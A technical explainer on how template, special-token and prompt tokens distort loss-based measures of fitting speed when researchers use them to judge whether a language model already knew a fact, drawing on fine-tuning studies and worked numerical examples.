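# Controlling for surface tokens when fitting speed is used to diagnose what a model already knows

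## What does fitting speed have to do with what a model already knows?

Fitting speed is the number of training steps or epochs a language model needs to reproduce a given training example, by some stated measure. Researchers sometimes treat it as evidence about the model's earlier state. If a model learns the answer to one question almost at once but needs dozens of repetitions for another, the usual interpretation is that earlier training had supplied the first answer but not the second. That interpretation rests on a careful experiment and on the assumption that the speed comes from the fact in the answer, not from its wording.

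### How a model fits an example

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Pre-training sets those probabilities from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model, much more briefly, on a smaller set of chosen examples, often pairs of a question and a reference answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair, "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris".

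During fine-tuning, the training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Paris" after the question. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the loss measures the length of the message needed to send the answer to someone who has a copy of the same model. That length is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. One such adjustment, made on a batch of examples together, is a step, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch.

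Many answers run to more than one token. If the reference answer were "The capital of France is Paris.", the loss would be an average over several tokens:

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The $x_t$ are the tokens of the question and the answer in order. The $m_t$ make up the loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that sets which tokens count toward the loss, commonly zero for the question and one for the whole answer. Conditioning on $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ is called teacher forcing. When the program scores a token, it supplies all the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. For example, even if the model would have opened with "It is" or "Lyon", the program gives it "The capital of France is" and then reads off its probability for "Paris".

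In the long answer, only "Paris" gives the fact that the question asks for, so it is the entity token (a longer name may take several tokens). The other words, the full stop and the invisible end-of-answer marker are surface tokens, which carry wording or format. "The capital of [country] is [city]." is a template, a fixed sentence with slots for the names, and it can be used for every question about the same relation, here "capital city".

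There are two common ways to decide that the model has fitted the example. One is to wait until the loss falls below some threshold. The other, exact match, is to let the model answer freely and check whether its output equals the reference answer, usually after light normalisation. The two can disagree because the loss is computed with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, while in free generation it has to continue from its own early mistakes.

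### Why a stored fact should fit quickly

A model whose pre-training text contained thousands of sentences linking France to Paris may still fail to reply "Paris" when first asked for the capital of France. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, and the question could reasonably be followed by a bare name, a full sentence, or another quiz question. The model has already learned the fact, but not which kind of reply the trainers want.

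Donoway and colleagues work through a toy version of this situation. A learner has $m$ candidate rules and no reason to prefer any of them, so its uncertainty about the rule is $\log m$. One example that fits a single rule and contradicts all the others removes all of that uncertainty. They note that real fine-tuning is messier, but the toy case shows why a handful of examples might be enough when the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Learning from some examples also helps the model fit others. Once questions about Peru and Japan have taught it to reply with a bare name, it can do so for France.

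A missing fact gets much less of this help. Learning that Lima is the capital of Peru does nothing to link an obscure district to its main town. Kaplan and colleagues describe facts of this type as "sparse, semantically isolated" and expect little generalisation from one to the next. The weights have to change for that particular pair, mostly through updates from that one example, which appears once per epoch. So the model should need few epochs to fit a known example, meaning a fine-tuning question it could already answer correctly before fine-tuning, and many to fit an unknown example, which it could not.

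The reasoning so far goes from knowledge to speed. Inferring knowledge from speed, as the diagnostic does, also requires assuming that not much else makes an example fast to fit.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Whether a model already knows a single fact is the smallest case of a larger question about fine-tuning. When a model performs better after fine-tuning, the training may have elicited an ability that was already present but hard to reach, or taught a new one by adding structure the model lacked. Donoway and colleagues point out that both can start from the same zero-shot performance (performance without worked examples in the prompt) and reach the same improved accuracy, so before-and-after scores aren't enough to tell them apart.

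Whether an ability is latent or absent matters when assessing a model for dangerous abilities. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while the barrier to an absent one is higher and easier to predict. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), for example, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and sometimes only one training example.

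Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on accessible support, their term for the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce under a finite budget of sampling and search. Training is elicitation if it only makes those behaviours more likely, and creation, roughly what Donoway and colleagues call teaching, if it enlarges the set. The definition is useful because it can be tested by sampling from the model before training. If the untrained model produces the right answer once in a hundred attempts, the answer was already within reach, even if training then greatly improves accuracy. The classification depends on how many attempts one is prepared to make.

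Donoway and colleagues' own measure, excess description length, is the sum of the losses on each training example just before the model first trains on it, minus the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of new examples. The difference is the information that the model absorbed and can use elsewhere. But this measure describes a whole training set, and a list of unrelated capitals and birthplaces contains little that the model can use elsewhere. Fitting speed is cruder, but it gives a figure for each example and takes almost no extra work to record during a training run that is already happening.

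### The experiment behind the claim

The evidence that known facts fit faster goes back to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). Their main question was whether training on new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones, and they looked at fitting speed to explain what they saw.

Their model was the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into short questions, such as "What is the capital of [E]?", whose answers are names or brief phrases. They trained on twelve relations and dropped questions with more than one correct answer.

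They first established which answers the model could already produce, using a procedure they named SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question they built ten different prompts, each of which opened with four solved questions about the same relation. A prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, would begin with four other places and their capitals. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.5. That makes 170 answers per question. They marked an answer correct if it matched the reference exactly, and also checked by hand for errors made by this rule. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

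| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some not | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
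| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The first three together count as known. This standard is generous, since one correct sample in 160 is enough, and it is similar to Li and Liu's accessible support. By this standard, 64% of the questions were known and 36% unknown.

The labels held up reasonably well in a later check. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of the categories, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. At the best stopping point, it correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. If the model had known many of the "Unknown" answers and missed them only because the prompts were awkward, it should have scored much higher than 1.8% on that category.

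For the main experiment they built training sets of 6,142 examples with different shares of unknown questions, taking the same share from every relation. Each training input was the instruction "Answer the following question." and the question, and the target was the answer alone. They updated all the model's weights for 50 epochs in batches of 128, or about 48 steps per epoch and 2,400 in all. After every epoch they tested the model on a development set of separate questions, used to choose when to stop training.

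In the set that was half known and half unknown, accuracy on the known training examples rose early, while accuracy on the unknown ones trailed far behind. When development accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs across the different sets, the model correctly answered most of its known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The same pattern appeared whatever the share of unknown questions. By epoch 50, training accuracy had reached 100%, so the two groups differed only in when the model fitted them. The main comparison pools the three known categories, and an appendix plots them separately.

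Gekhman and colleagues concluded that language models "struggle" to learn new facts through fine-tuning, by which they mean only that the models converge slowly. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to expose knowledge it already has, and the model learns this from examples of facts it already knows.

A second result gives some support to the idea that the two groups differ in more than speed. A simple regression predicted accuracy on the test questions, in per cent, from the examples that the model had fitted so far:

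$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of fitted examples of each kind, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variance. In the half-and-half set, fitting all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. It isn't obvious why answers that were merely awkward to reproduce would lower accuracy like this. But the regression describes the effect of examples once the model has fitted them, and doesn't explain why fitting them took so long.

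Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used a single model, though they reached the same conclusions with other learning rates. Later studies found similar patterns. Kaplan and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama models fitted known examples first. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) found that a model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a medical term's identifier code when it had some latent knowledge of the code, compared with 11.4 when it had none.

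Another worry is that Gekhman and colleagues did not assign facts to the known and unknown groups. They considered using invented facts as the unknown ones but decided against it, because a false birthplace for Barack Obama would overwrite something the model knows instead of adding something new. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the two groups of questions may differ in more than whether the model knew the answers. For example, "Hubbard County" and "Paris" differ in length and in how common the words are, regardless of what PaLM 2-S had stored about either place.

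Their bare answers at least left little room for stock phrases. The inference loses that protection when it is applied to full-sentence answers and fitting speed is measured from the loss. Donoway and colleagues warn about this case with a task whose answers take the form "The answer is X". A model learns the frame quickly and the content slowly, so the early drop in loss may come mostly from the frame, and they recommend scoring only the answer tokens. Both the frame and a stored fact fit fast because every example in the set helps to teach them.

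The diagnosis becomes less reliable as easy wording makes more unknown examples fit quickly. In EntityQuestions, 64% of the examples are known and 36% are unknown. If 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones fit within ten epochs (these rates are invented), an example that fits that quickly has a 94% chance of being known. If easy wording raised the rate for unknown examples to 50%, that chance would drop to 76%, not far above the 64% one could have guessed without any training run. So when known examples do fit faster than unknown ones, we need to check how much of the gap could come from the wording of the answers.

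## How can wording alone make an example look quickly learned?

The mean loss of an answer is a weighted average over its tokens, so it can fall steeply while the model's prediction of the fact stays where it was. Suppose an answer has $S$ surface tokens with an average loss of $\ell_S$, and $E$ entity tokens with an average loss of $\ell_E$. Its mean loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{S}{S+E}\,\ell_S}_{\text{surface part}} + \underbrace{\frac{E}{S+E}\,\ell_E}_{\text{entity part}}$$

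In an invented example, a model does not know the capital of some obscure district, and the reference answer is a sentence like "The capital of France is Paris." If each word, the full stop and the end marker take one token each, the answer has seven surface tokens and one entity token. Before fine-tuning, each surface token has a loss of 2.0 nats and the entity token has a loss of 6.0. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The mean loss is (7 × 2.0 + 6.0) / 8 = 2.5. Some steps later, the model has learned the template, and the loss on each surface token has fallen to 0.05. It has learned nothing about the district, so the loss on the entity token is still 6.0. The mean loss is now (7 × 0.05 + 6.0) / 8 = 0.79, a fall of 68%.

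In another invented example, the model could already answer the question, and the reference answer is a bare one-token name. Over the same steps, the loss on this example falls from 1.0 to 0.5, or by 50%. The model's probability for the right name has risen from 37% to 61%, while its probability for the district's capital is still about 1 in 400. But a researcher who ranks the two examples by how far their loss has fallen will conclude that the model fitted the district example faster, and may then conclude that it knew the capital all along.

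### Most of the tokens carry no fact

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In the eight-token sentence the fact has a weight of one eighth. The surface part supplies 1.75 of the initial 2.5 nats, so learning the template perfectly could remove 70% of the loss, and learning the fact perfectly could remove only 30%. In general, the largest relative fall that wording alone can produce is

$$\frac{S\,\ell_S}{S\,\ell_S + E\,\ell_E}$$

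with both losses measured before training. A rule such as "the example is fitted when its loss has halved" is therefore safe only if the surface tokens account for less than half of the initial total.

That share depends on how well the model already predicts the wording, as well as on the number of tokens. If the prompt already contains a few solved questions in the same form, each surface token might start at 0.1 nats instead of 2.0. The mean then starts at 0.84, and learning the template lowers it by only 5%. The example no longer appears to improve quickly, but its mean loss is low from the first step, which is a problem for a different kind of rule, discussed below.

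Names have a milder version of the same problem. One answer in the dataset that Gekhman and colleagues used is "Hubbard County". Teacher forcing supplies "Hubbard", which makes "County" fairly easy to guess, so averaging over the name's tokens also mixes harder and easier predictions.

### Every example practises the template

The model learns the template first mainly because it sees the template far more often than any one fact. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 examples with bare answers. If they had put every answer into one sentence template, the model would have seen the template 6,142 times in the first epoch and each fact once. Even with a separate template for each of their twelve relations, the model would have seen each template about 500 times per epoch on average.

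Training in batches adds to the difference. Each step averages the gradients of the examples in the batch, where an example's gradient gives the weight changes that would lower its loss fastest. When all 128 examples in a batch share a template, their gradients contain much the same change for the template, so averaging barely reduces it. The change that links one district to its capital comes from a single example, so averaging divides it by 128.

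Training on other questions helps the model with both known facts and the template, and a researcher can't tell from the mean loss alone which has improved.

A model can learn the form of an answer without learning all of its content. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on questions from an engineering course using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The models learned to organise their answers as Solution, Method and Teaching Points, like the reference answers. The researchers caution that a derivation in this format may look complete but still contain an algebra error. They compared finished answers, not loss curves, so their study doesn't show which part the models learned faster.

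### Sums, averages and thresholds

Averaging the token losses makes answers with many easy tokens look well fitted. Researchers can add up the losses instead, which gives the negative log of the model's probability for the whole answer. But each extra token raises this sum or leaves it unchanged, so long answers look badly fitted.

Suppose a model has learned two facts equally well, with a loss of 0.3 nats on the entity token in both. One answer is a bare name, and the other puts the name in the seven-token template, at 0.05 nats per surface token. The bare name looks better learned if we sum the loss over tokens (0.30 nats against 0.65), but the sentence looks better learned if we take the mean (0.08 against 0.30).

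Donoway and colleagues define their measure both per example and per token, and propose the per-token version for tasks whose examples vary in length. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for the length of the text but not for how much of it conveys the fact.

How the loss is averaged can affect learning as well as the measurement. If the training program averages the loss within each answer and then across the batch, the entity token in an eight-token sentence gets one eighth of the weight of a one-token answer. In a training set that mixes the two forms, the model may learn the facts given in sentences more slowly, even though the mean loss on those sentences falls faster. A program that averages over all the scored tokens in the batch at once gives every entity token the same weight.

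The rule for calling an example fitted also matters. If the rule is a 60% fall in mean loss, the district passes but the known bare name does not. Requiring a mean loss below 0.7 reverses this result and gives the right order, but only because the template is short. With 13 surface tokens instead of seven, the district's mean loss would be (13 × 0.05 + 6.0) / 14 = 0.475 once the model had learned the template, lower than the known name's 0.5.

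Both kinds of rule also have a bias that remains even when every answer is a bare name. Known answers tend to start with a low loss, so they have trouble meeting a relative rule. A known answer that starts at 0.2 nats has to reach 0.1 to halve its loss, whereas an unknown one that starts at 6.0 only has to reach 3.0, where the model still gives the right name a probability of 5%. An absolute rule can have the opposite effect and count a known answer as fitted before training begins. That result reflects what the model knew, but it measures the initial loss, not speed.

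### What wording does to the gap between known and unknown examples

The diagnostic compares groups of examples, so what matters is whether the wording affects known and unknown examples differently. Suppose that it doesn't: both groups use the same template, their names have the same number of tokens, and the surface losses are equal at every step. When we subtract one mean loss from the other, the surface parts cancel:

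$$L_{\text{unknown}} - L_{\text{known}} = \frac{E}{S+E}\left(\ell_{E,\text{unknown}} - \ell_{E,\text{known}}\right)$$

Wording can create a false gap in mean loss between two groups, or reverse a real one, only if it differs between the groups. When both groups share the same wording, equal entity losses give equal mean losses. Shared wording can still shrink a real gap, and a coarse threshold can then hide what remains.

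The table gives an invented case of each. Each sentence has seven surface tokens and one entity token, and the loss on each surface token falls from 2.0 to 0.05 in one epoch.

| Effect on the gap | Known examples | Unknown examples | Result after the epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it | Sentence, entity token stays at 1.0 | Sentence, entity token stays at 6.0 | The gap is 5.0 nats on the entity token but about 0.6 in the mean |
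| Hides it | Sentence, entity token stays at 1.0 | Sentence, entity token stays at 6.0 | Both groups drop below a mean loss of 1.0 in the same epoch |
| Reverses it | Bare name, 1.0 to 0.5 | Sentence, entity token stays at 6.0 | Mean loss falls by 50% for known and 68% for unknown |
| Creates a false one | Sentence, entity token 3.0 to 2.0 | Bare name, 3.0 to 2.0 | Mean loss falls by 86% for known and 33% for unknown |

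The last row covers the case where prior knowledge makes no difference to learning. This is probably the most dangerous case in practice, because the false gap lies in the direction researchers expect, so they have little reason to look for a mistake. The difference in wording could arise by accident if most of the known examples came from relations with formulaic answers and most of the unknown ones did not. Gekhman and colleagues took the same share of unknown questions from every relation, which guards against this as long as the wording varies only between relations.

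When examples share wording and the rule is relative, a difference in what the model knew at the start can look like a difference in learning speed. In the first row of the table, neither group has learned anything about its facts during the epoch, yet the mean loss has fallen by 91% for the known examples and 68% for the unknown ones. Learning the template removed the same 1.71 nats from each, which is a larger share of the loss for the known examples because they started with less. A researcher who labels the faster group "known" will be right, but could have done so from the entity loss before training.

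### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues (January 2026) treat this problem formally, starting from prequential coding, a method of sending data that they trace to work by Dawid and Rissanen in the 1970s and 1980s. They describe it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions.

Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions, and the length of her message is the model's loss on that answer. Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies of the model on the answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical, and move on to the next question. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent him any weights. They can train for more epochs without further messages because Bob now has the data.

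The total length is therefore the sum of the first-epoch losses, which Donoway and colleagues call the prequential minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a question and its answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before the model trains on them, and $\ell$ is the loss of the whole answer. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$, would need for the same number of new examples:

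$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

On a graph of the first-epoch loss, EDL is the area between the curve and the finished model's test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar area to estimate the description length of a trained model, but with the final model's loss on the training data as the lower boundary. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also uses the training data, and calls the difference between the prequential code and the finished model's code for the training answers "regret".

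For isolated facts, the choice of boundary determines what the measure counts. Suppose a model memorises 1,000 unrelated facts, each with an initial entity loss of 6.0 nats. The finished model saves 6,000 nats on those answers, and regret includes that saving. The memorised facts save almost nothing on new questions about other people and places, so EDL excludes them. The template helps as much with new questions as with old ones, so EDL includes it. EDL is right to include it, because the model has learned the template and can reuse it. But on a list of isolated facts written in full sentences, EDL would mostly measure how the model learned to phrase its answers.

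The absolute size of a prequential estimate also needs some caution. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than those from requential coding, a related scheme that uses a teacher model that can change as the student learns. Donoway and colleagues find that a low learning rate early in training inflates the MDL, and they advise keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing EDL across models or tasks.

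### The toy model of format learning

To show what wording does to EDL, Donoway and colleagues divide a task into a format, such as "The answer is X", and a capability, which is whatever the model needs in order to get X right. The format has an initial loss of $L_F$, which falls in a straight line to zero over $n_F$ examples. The capability has an initial loss of $L_C$ and takes $n_C$ examples, many more than the format. After $i$ examples, while the model is still learning both, the loss is

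$$L(\theta_i) = L_F\left(1-\frac{i}{n_F}\right) + L_C\left(1-\frac{i}{n_C}\right)$$

They then ask how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. Their Proposition 5.5 is that it may fall at first, while the model learns the format, and then rise or level off with the capability. The derivation in their appendix has it rising first. The two fit together if we work out the sums exactly, assuming one pass through the data. For training sets no larger than $n_F$,

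$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}\left(\frac{L_F}{n_F}+\frac{L_C}{n_C}\right)$$

which rises with $n$. (The appendix uses an approximation that roughly doubles the slope but leaves the direction the same.) For sizes between $n_F$ and $n_C$,

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \frac{(n_F+1)\,L_F}{2n} + \frac{(n+1)\,L_C}{2n_C}$$

The format term now falls, because the model has finished learning the format and the format's fixed amount of information is spread over more and more examples. The capability term keeps rising. If the format is quick enough to learn, the total rises briefly, falls, and rises again. Proposition 5.5 describes the curve from its first peak onwards, and the early rise may cover too few examples to show up in an experiment.

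In the invented sentence from the beginning of this section, the seven surface tokens give $L_F$ = 14 nats and the entity token gives $L_C$ = 6 nats. Suppose the model needs 20 examples to learn the format and 2,000 to learn the capability.

| Training examples | EDL per example, all tokens scored (nats) | EDL per example, entity token only (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.03 |
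| 300 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This matters because Donoway and colleagues use the direction of the curve to distinguish elicitation from teaching. EDL per example should fall steadily with more data if the model already has the ability, and may rise at first if the model has to acquire it. In the invented case, the model starts without the ability, but a researcher who scored every token would see EDL per example fall from 7.4 to 0.94 nats as the training set grew from 20 to 300 examples. They could easily mistake this for elicitation, just as they could mistake a fast fall in mean loss for evidence of prior knowledge. If they scored only the entity token, EDL per example would rise over the same range.

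The problem is worse when the facts are unrelated. The toy model assumes that each example helps with the others, so that capability eventually extends to new questions. If learning one capital doesn't help with the next, $n_C$ is in effect infinite and the capability term disappears. Only the format term remains, and it keeps falling beyond $n_F$ regardless of what the model knew beforehand.

Donoway and colleagues present their toy models as conceptual illustrations and chose straight-line learning curves because they are easy to analyse. They list the entanglement of format and capability as one thing the models do not fully capture. The derivation shows how wording could distort the curve and in which direction, but it includes no measurements from a real training run.

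### Which tokens to score

As an alternative to scoring only the answer tokens, Donoway and colleagues suggest normalising the outputs, for example by reducing every answer to the same bare form. Either approach removes the surface part from the formula, if one can tell which tokens carry the fact. In their appendix, they also suggest teaching the format beforehand, through solved examples in the prompt, clear instructions or earlier instruction tuning. That makes the surface loss small before the measurement begins but leaves the surface tokens in the average, so it helps with rules based on a relative fall in loss and does little for absolute thresholds, as with the sentence whose mean loss started at 0.84.

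Donoway and colleagues refer to a companion paper with experiments but don't name it. *Bits That Count* appears to be that paper, since it uses the same measure and reports the same contrast between elicitation and teaching. The researchers don't specify in its abstract or lay summary which tokens they scored. The definition of per-token EDL does little to clarify this, because it divides by the number of scored tokens, "typically, the label tokens across all examples", and a label can be a bare name or a full sentence. The tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, where the answer tokens are easy to pick out, and instruction following, where the wording may be part of what the model is supposed to learn.

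One of the companion paper's controls provides indirect evidence. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL drops to nearly zero when they randomly permute the labels. Permuting the labels breaks the link between each question and its answer but leaves any shared template intact, so a model that still had to learn the template should show some EDL. The near-zero result suggests that the scored tokens contained little format left to learn. It could also mean that the training sets were so large that the fixed amount that learning the format adds to EDL was almost nothing per token.

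## How large is the distortion in real training runs?

In real training runs, easy tokens can change a mean loss by a factor of two or three, sometimes more. The supporting studies measured losses or predictions token by token, or compared datasets with very different answers. None sorted its examples into known and unknown, so they show that the distortion can be large, but not that it explains the gap Gekhman and colleagues found or any other published gap.

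### Two unseen tokens in OpenAI's metrics

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models and reports loss and accuracy during training. OpenAI's documentation has little detail on which tokens these figures include, so researchers worked it out with a controlled test on GPT-4.1. They built four training sets of about 6,000 conversations each, in which the model's reply was always a one-token colour name. The sets used two, three, five or six colours in equal shares, and the model could do no better than guess among them.

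With two colours, guessing should give an accuracy of 0.50, but the reported figure was 0.83. The researchers' explanation is that the metrics cover three tokens. One is the colour, and the other two are tokens that the user never sees, probably an end-of-answer marker and some other special token. The model predicts both unseen tokens almost perfectly, so a reply with the wrong colour still gets two tokens out of three right and scores 0.67. A reply with the right colour scores 1. Guessing between two colours gives the average of these, 0.83. For $k$ equally likely colours,

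$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{2 + 1/k}{3}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\ln k + 0 + 0}{3}$$

| Colours | Guesses that are right | Reported accuracy | Loss on the colour (nats) | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.73 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.72 | 1.79 | 0.60 |

The measured curves agreed with these predictions for all four sets. For one-token answers, multiplying the reported loss by three and converting a reported accuracy $a$ to $3a - 2$ undoes the distortion. Without this correction, a researcher who counts an example as fitted when its reported loss reaches 0.5 would overestimate the probability that the model gives the right answer. Because the average includes two extra tokens, the loss on the answer itself is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% rather than the 61% implied by a loss of 0.5.

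Dividing every loss by three doesn't change which example looks better fitted, but the ranking can change when the answers differ in length. Suppose a two-token name and a six-token name both have a loss of 1.0 per token. If OpenAI adds the same two tokens to longer answers, which the researchers did not test, the mean loss would be 0.5 for the shorter name and 0.75 for the longer one. So even bare names, which seem free of surface tokens, would look better fitted when they are short. The researchers' preliminary runs with two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 suggested the same behaviour.

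### Scoring the prompt as well

The loss mask usually leaves out the prompt, but some training programs include it at full or reduced weight. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three instruction-answer datasets, trying ten prompt weights from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted like the answer).

In the set with short answers, an average example has about 179 prompt tokens and 15 answer tokens. The answer's share of the total weight is $C/(C + wP)$, where $P$ and $C$ are the prompt and answer lengths and $w$ is the prompt weight. This share is 7.5% at a prompt weight of 1, 45% at 0.1, and 89% at 0.01, the default in an option that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024.

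For a factual question, the scored prompt would include a template ("What is the capital of") and the name of the place. The model trains on the same question in every epoch and gradually memorises it. The mean loss then falls because the model gets better at predicting the question, even if it gets no better at predicting the answer.

Including the prompt in the loss also changed what the models learned. Huerta-Enochian and Ko had the trained models complete 10,000 prompts from the short-answer training set, then measured the overlap with the reference answers using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. Models trained with prompt loss weights up to about 0.1 scored near 80, and scores fell as the weight increased further. The training loss was steadiest at a weight of 1, where the models reproduced their training answers least closely.

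Researchers may still have good reason to include the prompt in the loss. On the short-answer set, giving the prompt a small weight improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, and the fitted optimum across all the benchmarks was about 0.24. At that weight, the answer accounts for only about a quarter of the total weight in the mean loss.

### Routine tokens in long answers

Dilution can be just as strong within the answer. Reasoning models write long solutions before giving a final answer, and developers often fine-tune other models on these solutions. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared solutions from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Both sets covered the same roughly 500,000 maths problems and contained only solutions with the right final answer. They fine-tuned four base models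 on each set separately.

The training loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones. The models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions did worse on new problems, even though their loss would suggest that they had learned their solutions much better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.5% on five maths benchmarks after training on DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss solutions. The other three models also scored higher after training on gpt-oss solutions, by about 5 points.

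To find out where the difference in loss came from, Li and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. That 75% can contribute at most 0.075 to the mean. If the mean is 0.25, the remaining quarter must have an average loss between 0.7 and 1.0, roughly three to four times the reported mean.

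Many of the hardest tokens were words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss ones. On a representative list of such words, training lowered the average loss from 3.54 to 1.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 4.08 to 1.78 for gpt-oss. The losses fell by nearly the same proportion, 57% and 56%, although the overall loss on the DeepSeek-R1 data ended at less than half that on the gpt-oss data. Li and colleagues conclude that the low loss on DeepSeek-R1 data is mainly a dilution effect, because those solutions contain more routine tokens, such as the steps of simple sums.

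A rough calculation supports them. If every token were either routine, with a loss of zero, or as hard as the listed words, hard tokens would make up 16% of the DeepSeek-R1 text and 34% of the gpt-oss text. Raising the loss on the DeepSeek-R1 hard tokens to the gpt-oss level would add only 0.04 to that text's mean loss, while the two means differ by about 0.35. The rest of the difference would come from the larger share of hard tokens in the gpt-oss text.

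However, the comparison of hard words is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew the words from the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, so both averages were likely to be high. They also studied only maths problems, with solutions from only two sources.

Their result shows that surface tokens are not always easy to predict. The easy tokens include arithmetic, which is content, and many of the hard ones are connecting words, which are closer to wording. A fixed template is easy to predict because it never varies, so it can make an example look fast to fit. When a sentence could equally well begin with "Perhaps", "Now" or "Let", the model cannot predict which, and the loss on that word stays high however well the model has learned the subject. Free wording can therefore make an example look slow to fit.

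### Comparing loss across datasets

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the final loss depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets built for commercial customers. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch and scored only the answers. They varied the learning rate and batch size between runs and measured the loss on separate validation examples.

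The number of scored tokens per example varied across datasets by a factor of 18 with Qwen3's tokenizer and 23 with Llama's. The choice of dataset explained 56–87% of the variance in final loss, while the learning rate and batch size each explained 7% or less. The number of scored tokens alone explained about 60% of the variance, and the model's loss before training explained only 1–2%.

The loss was higher in datasets with more tokens, whereas a long template would lower it. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the total number of tokens determines the achievable loss. But four datasets give only four token counts for each model family, however many runs there were, and the content of the answers changes along with their length. The table lists answer length and the loss floor for the Qwen3 runs with LoRA. The loss floor is the level that the fitted curve approaches as the models get larger.

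| Dataset | Scored tokens per example (Qwen3) | Fitted loss floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | 0.069 |
| Leasing | 219 | 0.311 |
| Security | 998 | 0.376 |
| Docs | 3,019 | 0.349 |

Answer length can't be the main reason the floors differ. The leasing answers are only about a third longer than the support answers, yet their floor is 4.5 times as high. The docs answers are nearly 14 times as long as the leasing answers, and their floor is only 12% higher. Support answers may be more formulaic or easier to predict from the request, but the customers' data is anonymised and the study doesn't separate these possibilities.

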